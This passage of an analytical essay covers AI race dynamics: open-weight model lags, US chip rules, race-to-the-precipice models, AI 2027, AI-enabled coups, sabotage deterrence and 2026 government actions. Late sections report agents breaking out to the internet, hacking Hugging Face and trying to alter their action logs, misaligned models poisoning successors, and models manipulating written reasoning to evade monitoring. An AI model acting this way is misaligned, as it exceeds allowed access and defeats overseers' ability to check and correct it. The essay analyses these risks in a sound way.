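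Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so open-weight models may look closer on public tests than they are on unfamiliar work. The difference would matter a great deal if research sped up. With sixfold annual growth and a tenfold speed-up, a four-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 390, and an eight-month lead by a factor of about 150,000.

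The same arithmetic applies to Mozilla's figures. The length of task that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so if open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled ten times as often, the same lag would make their tasks about 250 times as long. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models have been improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. The other measurements show little sign of this, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capabilities rose from three months to four.

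### How close the three leading companies are

The closest rivals of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is weak evidence about whether one company will win. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May, the three were very close. On 5 February, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that scored above 155. Google did so two weeks later, and Meta followed on 8 April. Google was the first to release a model that scored above 156, on 19 February, followed by OpenAI on 5 March and Anthropic on 16 April. Raising the threshold by one point therefore changes the order and widens the gap between the first and last of the three from two weeks to eight.

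The top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between November 2025 and March 2026. Most of the leads were much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In April, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 (interval 155.8 to 167.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 (interval 153.1 to 164.1). The scores are good evidence that no company was far ahead in public models, but they are too imprecise to show which one led.

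Anthropic seems to have done better since then. On the index Raschka uses, its models were the first to reach the levels that Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched, in June and at the start of September. Its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 3 December. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis use different tests, so the choice of index might explain part of the change.

All these comparisons use public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. To estimate the real lead, an outsider would have to take the gap between releases, add the time the leader held its model back, and subtract the time the follower held back its own. If the leader waits three months and the follower releases immediately, a public gap of one month means a real lead of four months.

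Changes in these delays can be even more misleading. If a company stops releasing its best models and uses them to speed up its research, its public scores will level off and its rivals will appear to catch up while its real lead grows. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, and want governments to consider requiring standard reports on this automation.

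### Moonshot and access to chips

The Chinese company Moonshot came within about two months of the best public models in November, and its case may soon show what happens to a follower that loses access to chips. A new American rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around those restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries (BIS, 2026).

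The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or several other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

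Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Even if each new Kimi model still came within two months of the best closed models at release, it would be about fourteen months behind by the time the next one appeared, compared with eight months on the old schedule. If each release instead brought no more improvement than before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with every model.

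Distillation makes it harder to tell how much of this is due to chips. In July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If Kratsios was right, Moonshot used American chips and learned from an American model to keep Kimi K3's lag to 95 days, so we can't tell from that lag how close it could have stayed without them.

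Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but better safeguards against distillation helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes the two pressures as acting together. Z.AI has since released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. A chip shortage can push a developer towards more efficient methods, but Z.AI's claim about its own model is weak evidence that it has found them.

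Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace the Chinese companies that can no longer rent their chips, The Business Times also reports. If those customers include the leading AI companies, the rule could lengthen their lead both by slowing their rivals and by giving them more compute.

Past training runs show that a follower can come close to the leader with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 after about an eleventh as much training. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, general progress over that period would have cut the compute needed only to about 43 per cent of GPT-5's. Distillation might explain some of the remaining difference, as might errors in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative. More compute also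 does not guarantee a lead. By the same kind of estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower.

These figures cover only the training of the finished models, not the experiments that produced the methods. A developer can copy a result cheaply without being able to produce the next one, so the new rule may affect Moonshot's chances of taking the lead more than its ability to copy others' results.

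The Japanese company Sakana AI thinks self-improvement could work with modest compute, and hopes it will become a public good instead of a "winner-take-all" asset. One of its systems found good solutions to hard optimisation problems with only 150 attempts. Another rewrote its own code and more than doubled its score on a programming test. These are real savings, but both systems were built around existing models, and neither shows that a small company could train a leading model. Sakana AI also plans to publish its work openly, which would help other small developers, but companies with more chips could use the same methods.

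### When one leader is likely, and when several are

If research sped up tomorrow, the public gaps suggest that a small group of leading companies could pull away from everyone else while staying close to one another. With sixfold yearly growth and a tenfold speed-up, a two-week lead is equivalent to a ratio of about 2, and an eight-week lead to about 16. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were two weeks apart, a good idea or a new data centre could change their order. Open-weight developers four months behind would face a ratio of 390.

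A single leader becomes more likely if one of those companies already has a hidden lead of several months or gets far more chips than the others. It also becomes more likely if companies stop selling their best models and copying stays slow while research speeds up. Each condition makes the others more damaging to rivals. For instance, a company short of chips can make up for it by copying the best models, but not if they are private.

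Several companies are more likely to share the lead if they have similar amounts of compute and similar internal models, or if ideas keep spreading in days or weeks. This is also more likely if *r* is below 1, because the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's would then shrink even if the follower never caught up. None of this requires the companies to cooperate. Two rivals with equal chips and equally good methods would stay the same amount of time apart even if they shared nothing.

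## Why companies and governments might converge on a single project

Rivals with similar chips and methods could stay within a few weeks of each other in progress for years if they remain separate. But companies can merge, and governments can take them over. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own creation has a reason to want one big project now, while no company is far ahead.

### How expecting a winner can help to produce one

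Suppose investors believe that the first company to automate its research will take most of the market. They should then back whichever company looks most likely to do so first. That company can spend the money on chips, which speed up its research and make it even more likely to win. This can happen even if a small lead wouldn't otherwise grow, because investors only have to believe that it would.

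So far the money has gone to several companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors could arrive at these figures by expecting both companies to prosper, or by expecting a single winner worth $3.4 trillion and giving Anthropic a 59 per cent chance and OpenAI 41 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the valuations whether investors expect a monopoly, but a company that can raise $30 billion is under little financial pressure to merge.

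A developer that falls behind might also choose to join the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building human-level AI first. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would judge the rival's values and chances itself, and it is still competing. Other companies share the risk without merging. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic and supply it with chips while training their own models, so each gains something if Anthropic wins.

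Security gives governments a different motive. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview with the researcher, explores an economy that AI and robots run almost entirely. A country that held back from building one could face rivals with economies ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as large as its own. A government that took this seriously would not want to leave the technology with a company that might lose it to spies.

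In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler expects the government to end up with the technology even if a company builds the first superintelligence. He argues that the company will sell itself to the government, the government will acquire it, or the system will become powerful enough to control the government. Competition regulators normally keep companies from merging into one, but he doubts they could restrain a superintelligent opponent. Before a superintelligence exists, they could still block a merger, unless their own government wanted one.

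### The race to the precipice

Many arguments for a single project rest on the idea that competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea.

There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

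A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. Teams don't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also loses ε/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and is now more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

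*se/μ = 1/n*, so *s = μ/(en)*

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each expects to win less often, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Greater hostility makes winning more valuable, and a larger μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do so if *s* − Δ is no better than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win, where *e* is the level of hostility. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the hostility reduces it to 40 per cent, and a lead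 of 1 would eliminate it.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
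| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing hostility always lowers the danger, and reducing the number of teams usually does too. Armstrong and his colleagues therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can be safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

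Surprisingly, the model is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because no team then discovers that a rival is close behind. The leading AI companies publish benchmark scores and have a fair idea of how close they are to one another, so they are nearest to the model's case in which every team knows the others' capabilities. This complicates the case for having companies publish more about their progress so that governments can oversee it.

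With only one team, the model's risk is zero, because it is built on the assumptions that a team with no rival has no reason to skip precautions and that complete precautions always work. Either assumption could fail in a real project. A government laboratory might hurry to meet a deadline even without a rival, and nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system completely safe.

### What later models change

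Several later models drop the assumption that each team chooses only once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many steps, and teams that ignore safety procedures move faster and avoid their cost. The pressure to ignore these procedures then depends on how long the race lasts and who is in it. Other papers look at ways to make losing less harmful to the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong's model to study developers' promises to give away part of any enormous profits. If the losers share in those profits, the promise has much the same effect as lower hostility between teams.

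*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and their opponents' choices and the events of the first round also mattered. So the danger may come as much from the follower trying to catch up as from the leader protecting a narrow lead. However, the race was short, a reckless player risked only its own payoff, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

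Countries may not behave like either kind of team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal powers that would both suffer from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. When each compares going first with letting the other go first, the shared loss cancels out, so even a terrible shared risk does not slow the race. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the option of a moratorium and finds that self-interest could lead countries to choose it. The models differ in whether a country believes that holding back could stop the technology or would only let someone else get it. Both models have just two players and treat each country as a single decision-maker.

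*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. When the companies race, they take 18 months to finish, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all three, chosen to maximise their combined earnings, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

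In this model, companies hurry mostly to beat rivals, rather than out of impatience or indifference to other companies' losses. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the monthly risks added together, by 0.083. A company motivated only by impatience and indifference would accept the delay unless it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that companies choose the racing pace. Delay helps because the model assumes that a year of safety research cuts every later hazard by almost two-thirds. The comparison still matters for the case for merging, because a merged company would have a good reason to slow down, but so would three separate companies under a binding rule. Voluntary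 restraint by one company achieves much less, since its rivals slow down only partly.

Complete openness would also slow the pace. If every company published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race. In practice, companies publish late and keep some discoveries private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a race could draw a company into government. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI to speed up its own research. China consolidates first because it is behind. In mid-2026, its government starts merging the country's best researchers into a group led by another fictional company, DeepCent, and sends new chips to one heavily guarded site.

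In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By autumn AI is doing nearly all of OpenBrain's research, and DeepCent is about two months behind. Someone leaks a memo warning that the newest system may be pursuing goals of its own, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee it.

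The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing, and AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down. To make this possible, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to transfer most of the chips of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. As in Armstrong's model, a larger lead allows more caution, but here it also leaves a handful of committee members with extraordinary power.

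In the scenario, the government adds guards after a theft, oversight after a leak and chips when it wants to slow down safely, but it never founds a project of its own. This shows how officials could end up with a single project without setting out to create one. The scenario is much weaker as a forecast, because a five-step story in which each step has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last has only a 17 per cent chance of happening in full.

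The forecasters have since changed their dates. Even in April 2025, 2027 was more like their most likely year than an average of their views. In December 2025 they published a new model that expected AI to take over coding several years later than the old one, mainly because they expected a smaller speedup from partly automated research. In 2026 they brought some dates forward again. They also seem to allow more time for progress after AI takes over coding. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about nine months after AI can do all coding, while in the 2026 worked example that Gan uses, 18 months pass before AI even surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

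That example also has three frontier companies, and they stay separate under its proposed remedy. Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. So far, the number of companies has been closer to this example than to the scenario. No American company has a lead like OpenBrain's, and in China, Moonshot and Z.AI still release competing models.

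### How a technical lead becomes power

A better AI system gives its owner power over others only if the owner uses it to defeat, replace or persuade people who could otherwise refuse. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. Breaking into a rival's networks requires skilled work and computers, while a new weapon also requires factories.

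The main obstacle to seizing power within a country has usually been the need for other people's cooperation. A president who attempts a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they would keep after armies and ministries had adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

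Competition affects these dangers differently. Exclusive access gives little advantage if a rival's system is nearly as good, so the group would probably need a lead of months rather than weeks, even if research were going ten times as fast as now. A system with a secret loyalty doesn't need to be ahead of its rivals if it is widely used. It would be most dangerous if every ministry bought from the same supplier, because no independent model would be available to check its work. An AI workforce that obeys one leader could put down a protest even if it were years behind the best technology.

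Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest requiring AI systems to obey the law rather than one person, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems. But sharing these systems with courts, legislatures or other companies also makes them easier to steal, which conflicts with the security that a single project is supposed to provide.

A company far ahead in AI research might need some time to turn its lead into practical advantages outside its own computers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, and that new technologies would still need experiments, materials and supply chains. Defensive gains could even make the world more stable. But governments would have to decide what to do about the company before they knew how much time it would need.

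### One project or several

The idea of a single project has official support. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version in *Multinational AGI Consortium*. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from trying.

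A single Western project would end the race between Western companies. It could stop for six months to study a worrying result without losing customers. It might also be easier to guard. If five companies each had a 10 per cent chance of having their best model stolen by spies in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 per cent chance, and a government could probably defend it better.

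But that one theft would give the spies everything, and a large national project would attract more spies than any single company does now. Nothing outside the project would contain its other failures either. If it relied on a flawed safety test, no competitor's different test would catch the mistake, and researchers who lost an argument inside the project could not take their ideas elsewhere.

The race would also continue abroad. China might treat a Western national project as proof that it had to build its own faster. The merger would then remove several commercial rivals but make the remaining rival more hostile. Armstrong's model provides an estimate of this tradeoff. With full knowledge and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 45 per cent with five teams and 23 per cent with two. Raising hostility to 1 brings the two-team risk to 42 per cent, so almost all the benefit of having fewer teams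 disappears.

Hadshar and Davidson weighed these points in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought centralising could make racing and security either better or worse, but would clearly concentrate power more. They tentatively concluded that it would be a mistake. Their conclusion assumes that several projects can be made safe enough. Someone who sees a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe under competition might accept a good deal of concentrated power to avoid it. Gan's comparison weakens this argument for merging, because most of the benefit comes from the slower pace, which governments could also impose on separate companies if they could enforce the rule.

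AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together, according to Chan and colleagues. A government that wanted a single project would therefore probably merge existing companies, or direct chips to one of them as in *AI 2027*, rather than duplicate that investment.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would stop any state before it gained a monopoly on advanced AI. They think a state would sabotage another country's AI project rather than lose everything to it, and that the threat of sabotage would deter each state from seeking a monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs.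 If those failed, a state could openly attack power stations or bomb data centres. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which they argue would be hard to hide and would invite attack.

Sabotage can matter even if it only delays a project. If a company is four months ahead and an attack ruins a three-month training run, its lead shrinks to about one month. Its rival could use the delay to catch up or negotiate.

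The argument works only if rivals can see what they are trying to prevent. Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that misses a breakthrough acts too late, and one that mistakes ordinary progress for a breakthrough may start a needless war. Satellites can find a new data centre, but an intelligence explosion driven by software would happen in buildings that already exist. It could also move faster than governments can decide what to do. If research were going ten times as fast, a government that took six weeks to decide would miss more than a year of progress at today's pace.

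Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an obvious attack. To stop a rival's AI project, a state would have to strike first, on incomplete evidence, and possibly against a nuclear-armed country. The rival might have backup copies and other data centres, so the attack could risk war and delay the project only briefly.

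Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states don't have to recognise superintelligence. They can watch for an attempt to hand all AI research to AI, which many employees would know about, and deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear limits. Such an attempt is a better thing to watch for than superintelligence, but companies are handing over research gradually. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, and a foreign government couldn't tell from that figure, or from 60 per cent, that it was time to act.

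The threat of sabotage is credible enough to worry a government, but it is too unreliable to prevent a monopoly. It could even lead companies and governments to work together. A company cannot defend its power supply against a foreign army, so if it feared sabotage, it would want its government's protection, and the government would probably ask for some control in return.

### What governments have done so far

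The American government has become much more involved in AI in 2026 but has not started to build frontier AI. On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

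Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is a task force that coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). One of its jobs is to decide what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

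The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it commissioned a study of AI risks and is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. An incident system would give officials some of the information they would need to take over a company, but they would need the same information to regulate it from outside.

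Public ownership has also been suggested. In July, Masnick (2026) criticised Trump's plan to discuss government stakes in AI companies, which Trump described as "almost a partnership with the American public", in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies*. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading companies each give American public funds 5 per cent of their shares. Equal stakes would give the government little reason to favour one company, since it would profit whichever company won.

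Full nationalisation has supporters and opponents outside government. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) replies to this kind of argument, noting that every major communications technology has prompted similar demands. But state ownership would not have to mean a single project. The American government owns three nuclear weapons laboratories and has long had two of them, Los Alamos and Livermore, compete on designs.

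The armed forces are also buying from several companies. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight of them to put AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). With eight suppliers, the department can use one company's model to check another's, which gives it some protection against secret loyalties. This also gives the government a reason to keep more than one supplier in business.

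A joint project with China looks much less likely than a national one. Days after the companies signed the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected even cooperation on safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

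## How much depends on what happens before full automation

Governments are still working out how to handle AI, and AI companies are deciding how much of their research to hand over to agents. If an intelligence explosion follows, the choices people make now could shape the outcome for a very long time. They could also matter much less than they seem to, because AI systems may soon do far more work than people could have done beforehand.

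### Who is in charge when progress speeds up

The period before full automation determines which projects are ahead when AI takes over the research, who runs those projects and how many chips they have. A lead of the same length in time means a much larger gap in capability once research speeds up, so a chip contract or a theft that shifts the lead by a month or two today could have a very large effect later.

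*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that leaders are slow to replace. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, and finding a successor can take months or longer. If research went ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would cover 40 years of progress at today's pace. Whoever held office when research sped up would probably make most of the important decisions.

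Researchers may also lose their influence. They can now refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, but refusing will have little effect once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union while companies still need them.

Some bargains are also easier to make before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to offer the deal. But the winner might be strong enough to break its earlier promise.

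### What one AI generation passes to the next

Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a flaw in one may carry over. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes one way this could happen. Companies often train a model to behave well by rewarding it for following a written set of principles, and another AI usually judges whether it has followed them. If the judge overlooks some kind of cheating, the new model may learn that cheating is rewarded, and it may then judge its own successor.

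A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might also deliberately pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that it could "poison" their development. They also describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. They were not trying to influence a later model, but people would need such records to catch a system that was trying to do so.

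A flaw in one generation of AI systems need not persist in later ones. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving from each generation to the next, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. If AI systems protect the flaw and raise the chance at each step to 99 per cent, its chance of surviving all ten rises to 90 per cent. Accidental flaws may therefore fade, but flaws that AI systems protect are much more dangerous.

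Successors can also be better behaved. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's main way of checking alignment is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and he says this is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. Without knowing which flaws remain, people can't be sure that the next generation will be free of them.

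### Institutions that cannot keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

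People would still think and talk at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Courts, elections and treaty negotiations would also take as long as they do now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

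Defences can be slower than threats for physical reasons too. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare many safeguards in advance, because legal and physical protections can take years to establish.

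Rules that people make now might also last through the explosion. The last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new ones by about 2027. The new agreements could determine whether the first country with cheap robots and rockets may claim whatever it can reach in space.

Some institutions move faster than this argument suggests. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models. Fourteen months later, the Department of War had arranged to put AI on its classified networks. Governments can buy tools quickly when they want them, but they are likely to take much longer to agree on limits to their own power or negotiate with a rival.

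### Shares of wealth that stop changing

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, argues that the distribution when human-level AI arrives could last much longer. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever owns resources also owns everything they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, someone who owns 1 per cent of the world keeps that share.

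This has not happened so far, mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Children often don't share their parents' values. Most of the world's income goes to workers, so by Christiano's figures someone with 1 per cent of the capital collects only 0.3 per cent of world output. Governments tax some of that. Owners also die, and their heirs and managers may want different things.

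Cheap AI workers could remove all these obstacles. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources would own about 1 per cent of its AI workers and collect their earnings. The owner could give them the right values and appoint one to manage the fortune indefinitely. Christiano thought AI systems might even win political representation, so owners with many of them would have little reason to fear redistribution. He considered all this plausible but "very far from certain".

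The argument depends on how well capital can replace labour. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that saving by the rich makes incomes diverge only if the two are good substitutes, meaning that the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1. On the standard view, which Trammell accepts, σ has been below 1 until now, but sufficiently advanced AI would push it above 1.

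*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives another reason why people's shares of wealth might stay fixed. If AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by starting a company, and if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. But shares would stay fixed only if people also saved at the same rate. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year, and one spends a quarter of the earnings while the other spends nothing. After 20 years, the one who spends nothing is 2.3 times as rich.

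People who expect shares to last have a reason to compete for them early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save more before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much they get afterwards. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it.

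Christiano's argument is about AI that can replace workers across the whole economy. If AI research is fully automated first, people will have some time afterwards to change who owns what. That could be several years if data are scarce in other fields, or only months if AI research goes very quickly.

### Why there may be no deadline

If AI takes over gradually, people won't lose their influence all at once. A company that owns the first advanced system can still keep people in charge of it, and a law passed a year late may still have most of its intended effect. Some of today's decisions could also wait until people know more.

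Gradual change may never seem urgent, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. But companies measure automation in different ways, so governments would also need to agree on how to measure it.

Safety work done late in the run-up to full automation may also be worth more than work done early. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

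### Five years of human work in two days

The same reasoning can make all human work look unimportant. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, human drug research today helps only until then, because what AI discovers later will far exceed what people found.

Suppose 1,000 people spend five years on AI safety, which comes to 5,000 researcher-years. A million AI systems, each as productive as one of those people, would do the same amount of work in less than two days. A million is below the range that Chan and colleagues estimate for a single company.

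The comparison assumes that all million systems work on safety and that each one adds as much as the first. The table shows how long they would need under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Time to match five years' work by 1,000 people |
|---|---|
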